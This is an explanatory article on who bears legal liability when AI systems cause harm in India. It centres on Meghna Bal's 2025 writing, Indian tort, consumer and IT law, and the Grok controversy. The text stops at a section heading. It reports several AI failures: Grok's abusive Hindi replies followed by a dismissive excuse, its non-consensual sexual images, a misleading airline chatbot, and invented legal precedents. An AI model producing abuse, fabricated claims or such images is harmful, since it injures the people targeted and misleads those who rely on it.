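# Meghna Bal on who should be liable when AI systems cause harm in India

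## Who is Meghna Bal, and what does Indian law already say about harm from AI?

Meghna Bal is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher who directs the Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi. In two articles from April 2025, she addressed who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, a question Indian law has not settled. The usual candidates are the developer (the company that builds the AI model or system), the deployer (the business or public body that puts it into use or offers it to the public) and the user (the person who gives it instructions or relies on its output).

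India has no separate statute on AI liability, and its government does not think the country needs a separate AI law yet. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued guidelines that leave AI to existing statutes for now, ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* reported. Anyone harmed by an AI system must rely on older law: the judge-made law of torts (civil wrongs), the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, and the Information Technology Act of 2000, which sets out when online platforms are liable for what other people post.

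### Bal's career and writing on AI

According to a biography at New America, an American think tank, Bal was a junior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, then set up and led the India office of the blockchain company Consensys, and later worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company. Bal joined the Esya Centre as a fellow before becoming its director. The biography lists competition, telecommunications, broadcasting, copyright and blockchain as research interests alongside AI. On the page for its podcast, *Access*, the centre describes its mission as empirical research that will prompt new policy.

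The news site ThePrint's byline also describes Bal as "an advisor to Koan", very probably Koan Advisory Group. In its *Response to Consultation Paper on Traffic Management Practices* (2020), a letter to India's telecoms regulator, Koan Advisory Group describes itself as a New Delhi advisory business that specialises in policy and regulatory analysis. According to inSIG's short biography *Vivan Sharan*, Sharan is a partner at Koan who advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, and he also sits on the Esya Centre's board. ThePrint marks the views in Bal's 2025 article as personal.

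Bal has published at least six articles on AI since 2023. ThePrint's *Posts by Meghna Bal* lists five of them, four from before 2025. On 23 February 2023, Bal wrote about access to supercomputers, under a headline that proposed moving it from the Indian Institutes of Technology to the private sector. An article of 25 September 2023 called for state funding to detect manipulated videos (deepfakes). Bal previewed the year in AI on 4 January 2024 and commented on a MeitY advisory about AI on 6 March 2024. Judging by their headlines, none of these four articles is about liability.

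The two articles of April 2025 do discuss it. Bal (2025) wrote *Grok*, about the chatbot of that name, for BasisPoint Insight on 7 April. A day later, ThePrint published *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*. Both articles respond to the controversy over Grok's replies to users in India, and both deal mostly with unlawful or false content. They barely cover injuries and damaged property, which take up most of the law below.

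### Negligence, strict liability and absolute liability

Negligence is the ordinary form of fault-based liability, under which a defendant pays compensation only for having failed to take reasonable care or having meant harm. The claimant has four things to prove:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, broadly because a reasonable person would have foreseen that carelessness could hurt someone in the claimant's position.
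2. **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person or, for a professional, of a reasonably competent member of the profession.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is not too remote a consequence of it.
4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Suppose a lorry driver reads a text message and runs into a parked car. The driver owed a duty to other people on the road and broke it by looking away. An attentive driver would have stopped, so the lapse caused the damage to the car. This meets all four requirements for negligence: duty, breach, causation and damage. If the brakes had instead failed without warning after a proper service, the driver would not be liable in negligence, even if the damage were the same. In *Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab* (2005), India's Supreme Court grouped the same requirements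 into three components by treating causation as part of "resulting damage".

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Under the rule, a person who makes a "non-natural" use of land by bringing onto it something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does escape. The defendant can still avoid liability by showing that the cause was an act of God, a stranger's act that nobody could have foreseen, or the claimant's own fault. Consent and statutory authority can also be defences.

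Indian law goes further for hazardous industry. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas leaked from a Shriram factory in Delhi. In the resulting case, *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court set aside the English rule as unsuited to a modern industrial economy. It held that an enterprise carrying on a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in that activity, and cannot use any of the *Rylands* defences. Under this rule, called absolute liability, a factory must pay even if its gas escapes because a saboteur opened a valve. The court also held that the larger and richer the enterprise, the more it must pay. Some judges later wondered whether the rule was only a passing remark, since the court had left the victims' claims to other proceedings, but in 1996 the Supreme Court treated it as binding in *Indian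 Council for Enviro-Legal Action v Union of India*.

Courts developed strict and absolute liability in cases about water, gas and chemicals. If software ran the valves at a chemical plant and released the gas, the plant's operator would be absolutely liable on the reasoning in *M.C. Mehta*, because the danger lies in the chemicals, regardless of who or what opened the valve. These doctrines are much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives false medical advice. Nothing escapes from anyone's land, and a court would first have to decide that offering a chatbot is an inherently dangerous activity. For most AI systems, that leaves negligence. Menezes (2026) points out in *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms* that courts and regulators must adapt this doctrine to the new setting.

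### Product liability under the Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act, which Parliament passed in 2019, gives consumers another way to seek compensation. Chapter VI (sections 82 to 87) lets them claim when a defective product, or a deficient service connected with it, causes harm. They take the claim to a district, state or national consumer commission instead of an ordinary civil court.

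The claimant must generally be a consumer, meaning someone who bought goods or hired a service for payment, or who used them with the buyer's approval. A person who bought them for resale or for a commercial purpose does not qualify, unless the purpose is to earn a living through self-employment. If the consumer has died, the legal heirs can claim. Consumer associations and the government can also file complaints. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that the Act's definition of a service excludes anything free of charge, and so perhaps the free versions of chatbots.

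"Harm" covers personal injury, illness and death, damage to property other than the product itself, and mental agony or emotional distress that accompanies an injury or such damage. It does not cover commercial or economic loss. The Act sets separate grounds of liability for three kinds of defendant.

| Defendant | Whom the term covers | Grounds of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Product manufacturer | Anyone who makes, designs or assembles a product or its parts, or puts their own mark on another maker's product | A manufacturing defect; a defective design; a deviation from manufacturing specifications; failure to conform to an express warranty; no adequate instructions or warnings |
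| Product service provider | Anyone who provides a service in respect of a product | A faulty, imperfect, deficient or inadequate service; a harmful act, omission, negligence or conscious withholding of information; no adequate instructions or warnings; failure to conform to a warranty or contract |
| Product seller (other than the manufacturer) | Anyone who, in the course of business, imports, sells, distributes, installs, markets or maintains a product | Substantial control over design, testing, manufacture, packaging or labelling; an alteration that was a substantial factor in the harm; breach of the seller's own warranty; a manufacturer who is unknown or beyond the reach of Indian law; lack of reasonable care in assembling, inspecting or maintaining the product, or failure to pass on warnings |

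The chapter combines strict and fault-based liability. A manufacturer is liable for a defective design however careful the design process was. Under section 84, it is also liable for breaking an express warranty even if it proves that it was not negligent in making the warranty. But some of the grounds for holding service providers and sellers liable require negligence or a lack of reasonable care.

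Section 87 sets out exceptions to liability. A claimant cannot sue the seller if someone had misused, altered or modified the product by the time it caused the harm. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or common knowledge. If the law allows a product to be used only by an expert or under an expert's supervision, a manufacturer that took reasonable steps to warn the expert is not liable for failing to warn the consumer.

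Whether software counts as a "product" depends on a definition written with physical goods in mind, which refers to articles, goods and substances "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state". Kumar and colleagues nonetheless think the Act's definitions are broad enough that they probably cover AI models and applications. They also report that no AI-related consumer case has yet reached the courts, so their reading is untested.

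### Safe harbour for intermediaries

The Information Technology Act, by contrast, protects defendants. Bal explains in ThePrint that before generative AI, online content came through two kinds of business. Publishers created their own material and were liable if it was unlawful. Intermediaries, such as social media platforms, carried material their users created, and legislatures in many countries gave them a safe harbour, meaning conditional protection from liability for other people's content.

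India's version is section 79, under which an intermediary is not liable for "third party information, data, or communication link" that it hosts or makes available. To qualify, it must either do no more than provide access to a communication system that carries other people's information, or avoid initiating the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases it must also observe due diligence and follow the government's rules.

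The Information Technology Rules of 2021 specify what due diligence requires. An intermediary must publish its terms, tell users what they may not post, make reasonable efforts to keep prohibited content off its service, and appoint an officer to handle complaints. Krishnamurthy notes in *India's AI Governance Regime* that amendments in February 2026 added duties for synthetic content.

An intermediary loses the protection if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly once it has "actual knowledge" or official notice. The Supreme Court narrowed the second condition in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), where it held that knowledge means a court order or a government notification. A complaint from the person whom a post defames is not enough. The news agency PTI has reported that intermediaries have 36 hours to comply. For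 synthetic content that the authorities deem unlawful, the limit is now three hours, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026).

If a platform loses safe harbour, the claimant must still prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong to hold it liable.

### One harm, several possible defendants

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which these rules are hard to apply. A hospital's AI diagnostic tool classifies a patient's cancer as benign, and the patient gets treatment too late. One company built the algorithm, a second integrated it into a medical device, a third supplied the training images, and the hospital chose to rely on the result.

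To succeed in negligence, the patient would have to identify a careless act somewhere in that chain and show that it led to the missed cancer. The developer can reply that it tested the model on good data and that the hospital ignored its instructions, while the hospital can say that it bought a reputable tool and could not see how it worked. The training images may have included too few patients like this one, but the patient has no access to them. When several careless parties together injure someone, the claimant may recover the whole sum from any one of them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Khenyei v New India Assurance* (2015), a road accident case. But the patient must still prove that at least one party was careless, and the defendants hold most of the evidence.

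The Consumer Protection Act makes this somewhat easier for the patient, who need not prove carelessness when a design is defective. But the patient must still place each company in one of the Act's categories. As Kumar and colleagues read the Act, data suppliers and model developers could both be manufacturers. A firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) might be a seller, and also a service provider if it runs the service itself. A company that only uses the model to serve customers would be a service provider. The Act would then cover everyone in the chain, but it has no way to divide responsibility among them, because its grounds for liability depend on knowing what each party contributed. A hospital that adjusts the tool to its own scanners has changed the product, and it may be very hard to establish whether the error came from the original model or the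 adjustment.

The user's role makes liability for chatbots harder to assign. In product liability, the user is normally the person who was hurt. But a chatbot's user may have asked for the text that harms somebody else, and the victim may never have bought or used the service, in which case they have no claim as its consumer. The user's role also complicates the platform's immunity under Section 79. The Delhi High Court has distinguished passive intermediaries from active ones, which may forfeit their immunity, in rulings that the Supreme Court Observer traces to *MySpace* in 2016 and *Christian Louboutin* in 2018. A chatbot's user writes the prompt, but the platform controls the model's configuration, training data and filters, which all shape the reply. This makes it hard to classify the reply as third-party information, even though the user helped produce it.

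## Who does Bal think should answer for what an AI system produces?

Bal thinks that the platform, the developer and the user share responsibility for what a generative AI system produces. Bal made this argument in response to a dispute in India in March 2025 over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok runs on the social network X, which Musk also controls. Users can tag Grok in a post, as the web magazine DESIblitz explains, and it replies publicly.

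In the middle of that month, Grok answered an X user with abuse in Hindi and then wrote that it had only been having a little fun, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025). Waghre's *X in India* (2025) reports that Indian users also made political requests, such as asking Grok to list and rate false statements by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and to name influencers who spread fake news. Most of the accounts Grok named were right-wing. Supporters of Modi's party responded by asking for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts, and Grok often disputed their claims.

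MeitY contacted X to find out why Grok was using abusive language, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). The ministry sent no formal notice. One official told the Hindustan Times that a key question was whether responsibility for the replies lay with the user who wrote the prompt, xAI as the chatbot's creator, or X as the intermediary that made it available (Agrawal, 2025, *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*). A government source thought X was "prima facie" responsible, but called this a personal view that still needed legal scrutiny, according to ThePrint's *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content*. The government also told X that it might act against both the platform and users who asked such questions, according to The Wire's *Govt in Touch With Elon Musk's X*.

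### Liability and control

Bal starts from how much control a business has over content. Publishers, which are liable for their content, control almost all of it. Intermediaries, which get safe harbour, can do little to control users' posts in advance. Generative AI falls in between, with what Bal calls a "moderate ability to control content". The developer can build a system that refuses certain requests, but the user decides what to ask, so the output depends on both.

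Neither of the older categories therefore fits. Bal writes that regulators must decide how far to treat systems like Grok as publishers with strict duties, and whether to set up a system of due diligence instead. Bal does not choose between these options, but calls in ThePrint for an approach that recognises "the shared responsibility between platforms, developers, and users".

But nobody is liable unless the output is unlawful. Bal points out that Article 19(2) of India's Constitution allows the government to restrict speech only on listed grounds, such as defamation and public order. Offending the majority is not one of them, and a court must decide whether a particular statement falls under a listed ground. Much of what Grok wrote in March 2025 may not have fallen under any of them. One official told The Hindu, in a remark relayed by The Wire, that officials were still "examining if any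 law has been violated".

Control is a sensible basis for liability, but a company partly chooses how much control to have. Bal notes that Grok answers requests that other chatbots refuse, and that nobody outside xAI knows exactly what guardrails it has. DESIblitz reports that Grok also has a paid "unhinged" mode meant to give provocative answers. If liability depended on the control a company actually exercised, xAI could reduce its liability by building fewer guardrails. To prevent this, courts would have to ask how much control the company could reasonably have exercised. Bal's articles do not address this problem.

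### Grok and Perplexity on X

In the Grok dispute, xAI was the developer and X the deployer. Bal asks whether Grok forms part of X's intermediary service. If it does, Rule 3(1)(b) of the Information Technology Rules of 2021, the due diligence rule on prohibited content, may require X to make Grok refuse some requests.

The rule's text is wider than Bal's description of it as a duty concerning what users share. An intermediary must make "reasonable efforts by itself, and to cause the users" not to publish prohibited content, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 3(1)(b) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2021). If Grok is part of X's service, its replies are arguably X's own posts, and X would have a duty to keep prohibited content out of them whether or not any user shared it. The government has applied the rule to chatbots before. In November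 2023 and February 2024, a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that answers from Google's chatbots had broken it, though Waghre notes that he did not explain how.

But the rule applies only to intermediaries, and X may not be one when Grok is replying. The Information Technology Act, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, defines an intermediary as someone who stores or transmits a record, or provides a service related to it, "on behalf of another person". X clearly does this for a user's post, but it is much less clear on whose behalf X publishes a reply that Grok wrote.

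SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, argues that generative AI platforms are not intermediaries, because they generate content instead of simply hosting it. Its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* says that only a change to the Act could make them intermediaries. On this reading, X is not bound by Rule 3(1)(b) for Grok's replies but also loses its safe harbour for them, since section 79 protects only intermediaries. An article in The Quint reached the same conclusion about safe harbour in January 2026, after Grok had generated sexually explicit images. MeitY nevertheless relied on X's duties as an intermediary in that episode, according to Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*.

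Bal then asks whether the rules would differ for Perplexity, another company whose chatbot runs on X. By March 2025 people could tag Ask Perplexity in much the same way as Grok, as KOCPC's *Not just Grok! Ask Perplexity, an AI search service supporting Chinese conversations* (2025) described. Readers would see little difference between the two services' replies.

Bal leaves the question open, but the definition of an intermediary suggests that the rules would differ. An outside company supplies Ask Perplexity's replies, so X carries them much as it carries anybody's posts. X would have a good claim to safe harbour, at least until a court or the government ordered it to remove something. Perplexity would answer for the replies as both developer and deployer. *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects*, by the Indian law firm DSK Legal, also distinguishes AI that a platform merely hosts for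 someone else from AI that the platform has integrated into its own service.

Bal's idea of control leads to the same answer. X and xAI can change how Grok replies. X can delete Ask Perplexity's posts or suspend its account, but Perplexity decides what the chatbot does. Gülen (2025) reported in *Perplexity’s chatbot now generates videos on X for free* that in June 2025 Perplexity enabled the chatbot to generate eight-second videos, which no other bot on X could do at the time.

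Common ownership would be a poor test of whether X should answer for what Grok produces. When the dispute began, xAI and X were separate companies with the same owner. By the time Bal's articles appeared in April, xAI had bought X. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) puts the price at $33 billion. Under an ownership test, X's legal position could have changed within weeks even though Grok worked as before. It makes more sense to ask who configures the chatbot and who decides to publish its replies.

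Rohit Kumar, a founding partner of the policy firm The Quantum Hub, told DESIblitz that the biggest issue with Grok was its integration with X, because its replies go straight onto a social network where they can spread unchecked. The same reply in a private chat would reach one person. On this view, X is responsible as the deployer, separately from xAI's responsibility for how the model behaves.

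### Moffatt v Air Canada

Bal cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute about an air fare, to show that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

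The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a form of fault-based liability for careless statements. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that relying on it had been reasonable. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and customer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

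Bal takes from this that "platforms hosting AI tools might be held liable" for what the tools tell people. The decision supports a narrower conclusion, because Air Canada was a deployer that gave its own customer wrong information about its own fares. It was not hosting another company's service, as X does with Perplexity. The tribunal's remark that a company is responsible for everything on its website fits Grok better, since X chose to build Grok into its platform. Even so, most of the people Grok might harm are in a different position from Moffatt. For example, a politician whom Grok defames has not relied on its reply and may have no commercial relationship with X, so a claim for negligent misrepresentation would fail. The politician would have to sue for defamation, which the tribunal did not consider.

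The decision also does not address developers. Moffatt claimed only against Air Canada, and the tribunal did not ask who had built the chatbot. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the Canadian law firm McMillan, says it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such terms could protect a deployer.

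DESIblitz reports that Bal raised the case when discussing whether Grok could face criminal liability, and adds that the courts had treated the AI as a publisher. In fact, the tribunal awarded civil damages for a careless statement, and its reasons do not mention publishers. The decision carries little authority and does not bind Indian courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow specialists in private law, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Bal accepts that in India the question remains a "gray area" because the user and the AI create the content together.

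### Users who set out to cause harm

Bal is more concerned with users who deliberately obtain harmful material than with users like Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and lost money. Many developers build in guardrails. ChatGPT, in Bal's example, refuses to recreate images of celebrities because doing so could violate their rights over their own likeness. Sophisticated users can sometimes get around these guardrails, and developers find such attacks hard to anticipate and prevent. Bal therefore argues in ThePrint that the situation "may warrant regulatory concession and provision of safe harbour".

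This would be a new kind of safe harbour, because Section 79 protects companies that carry other people's content, whereas Bal wants to protect a company whose own system generated the content, on the ground that somebody misused it. Bal suggested to DESIblitz that the new rules could borrow from the licence agreements, codes of conduct and content policies that some companies already have for their models. A company might then keep its protection if a user did something these documents prohibited. One objection is that companies write the documents themselves, so if a breach were enough, a company could prohibit every harmful use and leave the user with all the liability.

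Part of this protection exists already, because a company with good guardrails can answer a negligence claim by arguing that it took reasonable care. Safe harbour would matter more in defamation, where a publisher can be liable even if it was not careless.

The difficulty of stopping attacks is also a weaker excuse than it seems. If developers know that determined users will defeat some guardrails, they can foresee the harm. A court might accept that xAI could not have blocked every harmful reply and still find the company careless for letting Grok post replies publicly without further checks.

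Bal goes beyond the ThePrint proposal in BasisPoint Insight, warning that a law which ignores the user could become a "nuisance law", under which companies are liable "even when users intentionally try to elicit harmful responses". Suppose one user spends hours defeating a chatbot's guardrails to obtain a defamatory story about a neighbour, while another simply asks for such a story and gets it because the developer never tried to prevent it. Both users wanted the harmful text, but only the first developer has a good case for relief, because it had tried to prevent such output. Read literally, Bal's warning would support relief for the second developer too.

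Most of what happened in March 2025 looks more like the second case. Users asked Grok blunt or rude questions in public, and Grok, as Bal observes, tends to match the user's tone, "slur for slur". Grok normally behaves this way, so under Bal's argument, safe harbour would probably not have protected xAI or X if any of those replies had been unlawful.

Courts would also need to know what the user had typed. According to The Wire, an official complained during the dispute that the prompts behind Grok's replies were not always visible. The company usually holds the full record of a conversation, so it could reasonably be required to prove a user's misconduct if it wants protection on that basis. Bal does not discuss who should bear the burden of proof.

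Bal does not call for the prosecution of users either. The user's role appears in both articles mainly as a reason to limit the company's liability. The government went much further when it warned that it might act against people for their questions, a possibility Waghre called "deeply concerning".

### How to divide the liability

Neither of the April 2025 articles gives a rule for dividing liability among the three parties. Bal's earlier overview of the field in ThePrint, *2024 will be the year of AI. Here's what to expect*, doesn't give one either. It only expresses a hope that organisations will deploy AI responsibly.

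Suppose a user asks Grok to accuse a shopkeeper of selling fake medicine. Grok posts the accusation, X's users spread it, and the shopkeeper loses ₹10 lakh (one million rupees) in sales. A court could order xAI and X to pay the whole sum and let them recover some of it from the user. It could order xAI, X and the user to each pay a fixed share. It could also make the user pay everything, because they asked for the false accusation. All three outcomes are compatible with "shared responsibility", but the shopkeeper's chance of being paid differs greatly between them.

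One could infer from Bal's emphasis on control that each party should answer for what it could reasonably have prevented. In the shopkeeper's case, xAI would answer for a model that readily makes up accusations against real people, X for publishing the reply and leaving it up, and the user for asking. A court applying this rule would still have to decide how much each should pay and who covers the user's share if the user has no money.

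Indian policymakers have not settled the matter either. The government had relied on existing statutes, but by July 2026 it was working on a proposed AI law and reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour, according to Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It*. Manish Mohta, who runs Learningspiral.ai, told the magazine that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties" but, like Bal, did not say in what proportions.

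## Why does Bal oppose blanket rules, and what would replace them?

Bal opposes blanket rules on AI mainly because the same output can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, and a regulator cannot know in advance which it will be. Bal would leave many of these judgments to courts after the fact and match any other rules to the risk. The main example of what Bal objects to is MeitY's attempt in March 2024 to make companies ask permission before releasing some AI models.

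### The advisory of March 2024

In April 2023 the government told Parliament it was not considering a law on AI, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Worries about deepfakes then grew, and on 26 December MeitY sent online platforms an advisory about misinformation.

A second advisory followed on 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies would need the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". Platforms also had to label output that could pass for genuine and report to MeitY within 15 days on what they had done. The ministry threatened penalties under the Information Technology Act, although advisories are not binding under Indian law.

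Critics warned of a new "license-raj", a reference to the permits that controlled Indian industry until 1991. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, replied on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to startups, though the advisory contained no such exemption. He also claimed that it would help shield AI companies from liability, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Presumably he meant that a company would be harder to sue if it had permission and its users knew that its model was unreliable. But a ministry's permission would not have stopped a court from finding the company careless.

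On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that required neither permission nor a report. Companies could release unreliable models if they labelled the output as fallible. Platforms had to ensure that people did not use AI to produce content prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b), and MeitY now warned that users could face prosecution too.

In her ThePrint article, Bal dates the licensing demand to 2023, perhaps because she confused it with the December advisory on deepfakes. The BasisPoint Insight article gives the correct year, 2024.

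Bal also describes the demand as a licensing regime for "all AI systems in the country", which is broader than the advisory's wording. But MeitY never defined "untested", and every generative model makes mistakes, so a cautious company might well have concluded that it needed permission. Bal's example is a food delivery app's customer care bot, which may give a customer the wrong delivery time. On a strict reading of the advisory, it would have needed the same permission as a chatbot that gives medical advice.

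### Context and free speech

Bal imagines a historian who lawfully uses a chatbot to list examples of hate speech for a book on the subject. Someone who uses a chatbot to produce similar material and spreads it to incite violence may be breaking the law. In BasisPoint Insight, Bal adds that a character in a novel or screenplay might also use hate speech.

A rule set in advance works badly in these cases. If developers had to block all hate speech, the historian and the novelist would lose a lawful use of the tool. But requiring developers to allow it for research and fiction would let the agitator claim to be writing a novel. A court that hears the case later can look at what each person did with the text.

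This argument is persuasive for words that do harm only when someone publishes them in a certain way. It has little force where context hardly matters, as with sexual images of a real person made without consent. It also barely applies to many AI systems that do not produce speech for the public. A tool that classifies tumours should give the right answer whoever uses it, and India already regulates diagnostic software as a medical device before it goes on sale.

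Bal's constitutional argument rests on Article 19(2), which lists eight grounds for restricting speech: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. A licensing system would make it easier for officials to go beyond this list, for example by delaying a chatbot that is rude about politicians. In February 2024, shortly before the first March advisory, Chandrasekhar complained about a Google chatbot's answer on Modi.

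Article 19(2) limits what speech the state may forbid. It is less of an obstacle to rules that require developers to test their models or keep records, since these need not ban any speech. It also does not specify who should pay when a chatbot's bad advice injures someone.

### Unpredictable output and small companies

A generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Bal therefore considers it impractical to require permission for inherently "unreliable" models. An official could test many prompts and still not know how the model would answer the next one.

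But regulators often approve products whose effects they cannot predict in each case. Drug trials, for example, show roughly how many patients will suffer a side effect, though not which ones. Tests could similarly estimate how often a chatbot invents accusations against real people, and a rule could set a maximum rate. Unpredictability is a good reason not to demand a guarantee for every output, but it does not rule out testing before release.

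Bal's other practical concern is cost, since small companies may lack the staff and money to comply with complex rules. Bal also thinks policymakers pay too much attention to a few prominent firms. Nachiappan (2024) reports in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that startups made a similar complaint in March 2024, when they warned that the advisory favoured large companies that could afford to comply. Bal mentions that the government had received 200 applications from AI startups, which suggests that many small firms could be affected. Bal does not estimate what any rule would cost them.

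An exemption for small firms could solve much of this problem. The Information Technology Rules already impose some duties only on social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Leaving matters to the courts can also be expensive for startups, because a single lawsuit could cost more than following a clear checklist.

A company's size is also a poor guide to the risk it poses. A three-person startup could build a diagnostic tool that hospitals across India rely on. Bal wants rules to be proportionate to risk and light enough for startups, but for this company the first aim would require strict rules and the second lenient ones. In the articles, Bal does not say which aim should take priority.

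### Courts, due diligence and guidelines

Bal writes that ex-post review, often by courts, "might be a more suitable approach in many situations". This wording does not exclude rules that apply before harm occurs, and some of Bal's other suggestions are rules of this kind.

One is a system of due diligence, which Bal offers regulators as an alternative to treating chatbots as publishers. If the law treated xAI as a publisher, the company might be liable for defaming the shopkeeper whom Grok falsely accuses of selling fake medicine, even if it had been careful. Under a due diligence system, xAI would be protected if a court found that it had taken the steps the law required, such as filtering accusations against private individuals and acting on complaints. But xAI would have to set up the filtering before anyone complained, so due diligence is partly an ex-ante rule.

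Bal also wants guidelines that suit the many uses of generative AI and are "proportionate to the risk at hand". The articles do not specify levels of risk, who would write the guidelines or whether they would be binding. As a hypothetical example, a food delivery bot might have to do little more than disclose that it is a bot, while a chatbot that posts publicly on a social network might need filters, records of its prompts and a quick way to correct false statements.

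Bal wrote an article in September 2023 under a headline proposing that the state fund the detection of manipulated videos. Reliable detection would make ex-post review more practical, since a court often has to establish whether a video is genuine before it can decide anything else.

### Fault-based or strict liability?

Bal does not say in either of the April 2025 articles whether companies should be liable only when they are at fault. Her preference for ex-post review does not settle the question, because courts also apply strict liability after the event.

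Other parts of the articles suggest that Bal leans towards fault-based liability, though this is an inference. Due diligence protects a company that took the required precautions, much as negligence law protects one that took reasonable care. Bal's proposed safe harbour would similarly protect developers when a user defeats their guardrails. Bal also considers the intent behind content important and objects to laws that make companies pay regardless of how the user behaved.

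Bal does not, however, rule out treating chatbots as publishers, which would bring stricter liability for defamation. Bal also takes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to mean that a platform might be liable "regardless of whether a human or an AI generated" the information. The tribunal found the airline negligent, though Bal's reading may sound like strict liability.

The inference also covers only harmful content. Someone could consistently favor fault-based liability for a chatbot's defamatory replies and strict liability for a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian. Bal does not discuss such accidents or the Consumer Protection Act, which already imposes some strict liability.

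### Acting before the harm

Ex-post review leaves companies unsure of their duties until a court rules, and it comes too late to prevent the harm.

Bal argues in ThePrint that a ruling on one use of AI cannot simply be applied to others, which adds to the uncertainty. A developer that lost a case over a screenplay would learn little about its duties for news summaries. Companies could learn more in advance from due diligence rules and guidelines. But the more detailed these became, the more Bal's system would resemble the ex-ante regulation that Bal calls "very challenging".

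The delay is harder to excuse. On 2 January 2026, MeitY sent X a notice about sexually explicit images that Grok had made of people without their consent. By then the images had flooded the platform and caused a public outcry, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*. MeitY gave X 72 hours to report on its response but opened no dedicated investigation into Grok as an AI system, Tech Policy Press notes. A court could still have punished those responsible or awarded damages, but it could not have made people forget the images. For this reason, LiveLaw's *Deepfakes & Deception* argues that punishment after the event should not be the main way to regulate deepfakes.

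Courts do not always take years. Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that on 1 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament, complained about deepfakes. But the posts were already public, and few victims have an MP's means to go to court.

Ex-post review works better when a court can undo the damage. A day after the Delhi ruling, the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because they relied on precedents that AI had invented. It also directed the Bar Council of India to form a committee on disciplinary rules for advocates who cite such fakes. The court could cancel the orders, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* could make the airline pay back money, but courts have no equivalent remedy for someone when fake nude images of them have spread online.

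A ban on generating such images is compatible with Bal's reasoning because it would be narrow, not a blanket rule. The images have almost no lawful use, the harm is grave and hard to reverse, and "decency or morality" is one of the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2).

India's current rules on synthetic content are broader than that. Intermediaries must use automated tools or other technical measures to stop users from creating or spreading synthetic content that breaks any law, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI Safe Harbour Status Dependent on Function*. They must also attach traceable metadata to the synthetic content they allow. The law firm Freshfields explains that the 2026 amendments require them to remind users of the penalties every three months instead of once a year.

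Bal's argument about context applies more to the duty to filter unlawful content than to the duty to attach metadata. A company can label a video as machine-made in its metadata without deciding whether the video is lawful. But a filter for everything unlawful must recognise defamation and incitement, which even a court may find difficult without knowing the circumstances.

### From the 2025 guidelines to a planned law

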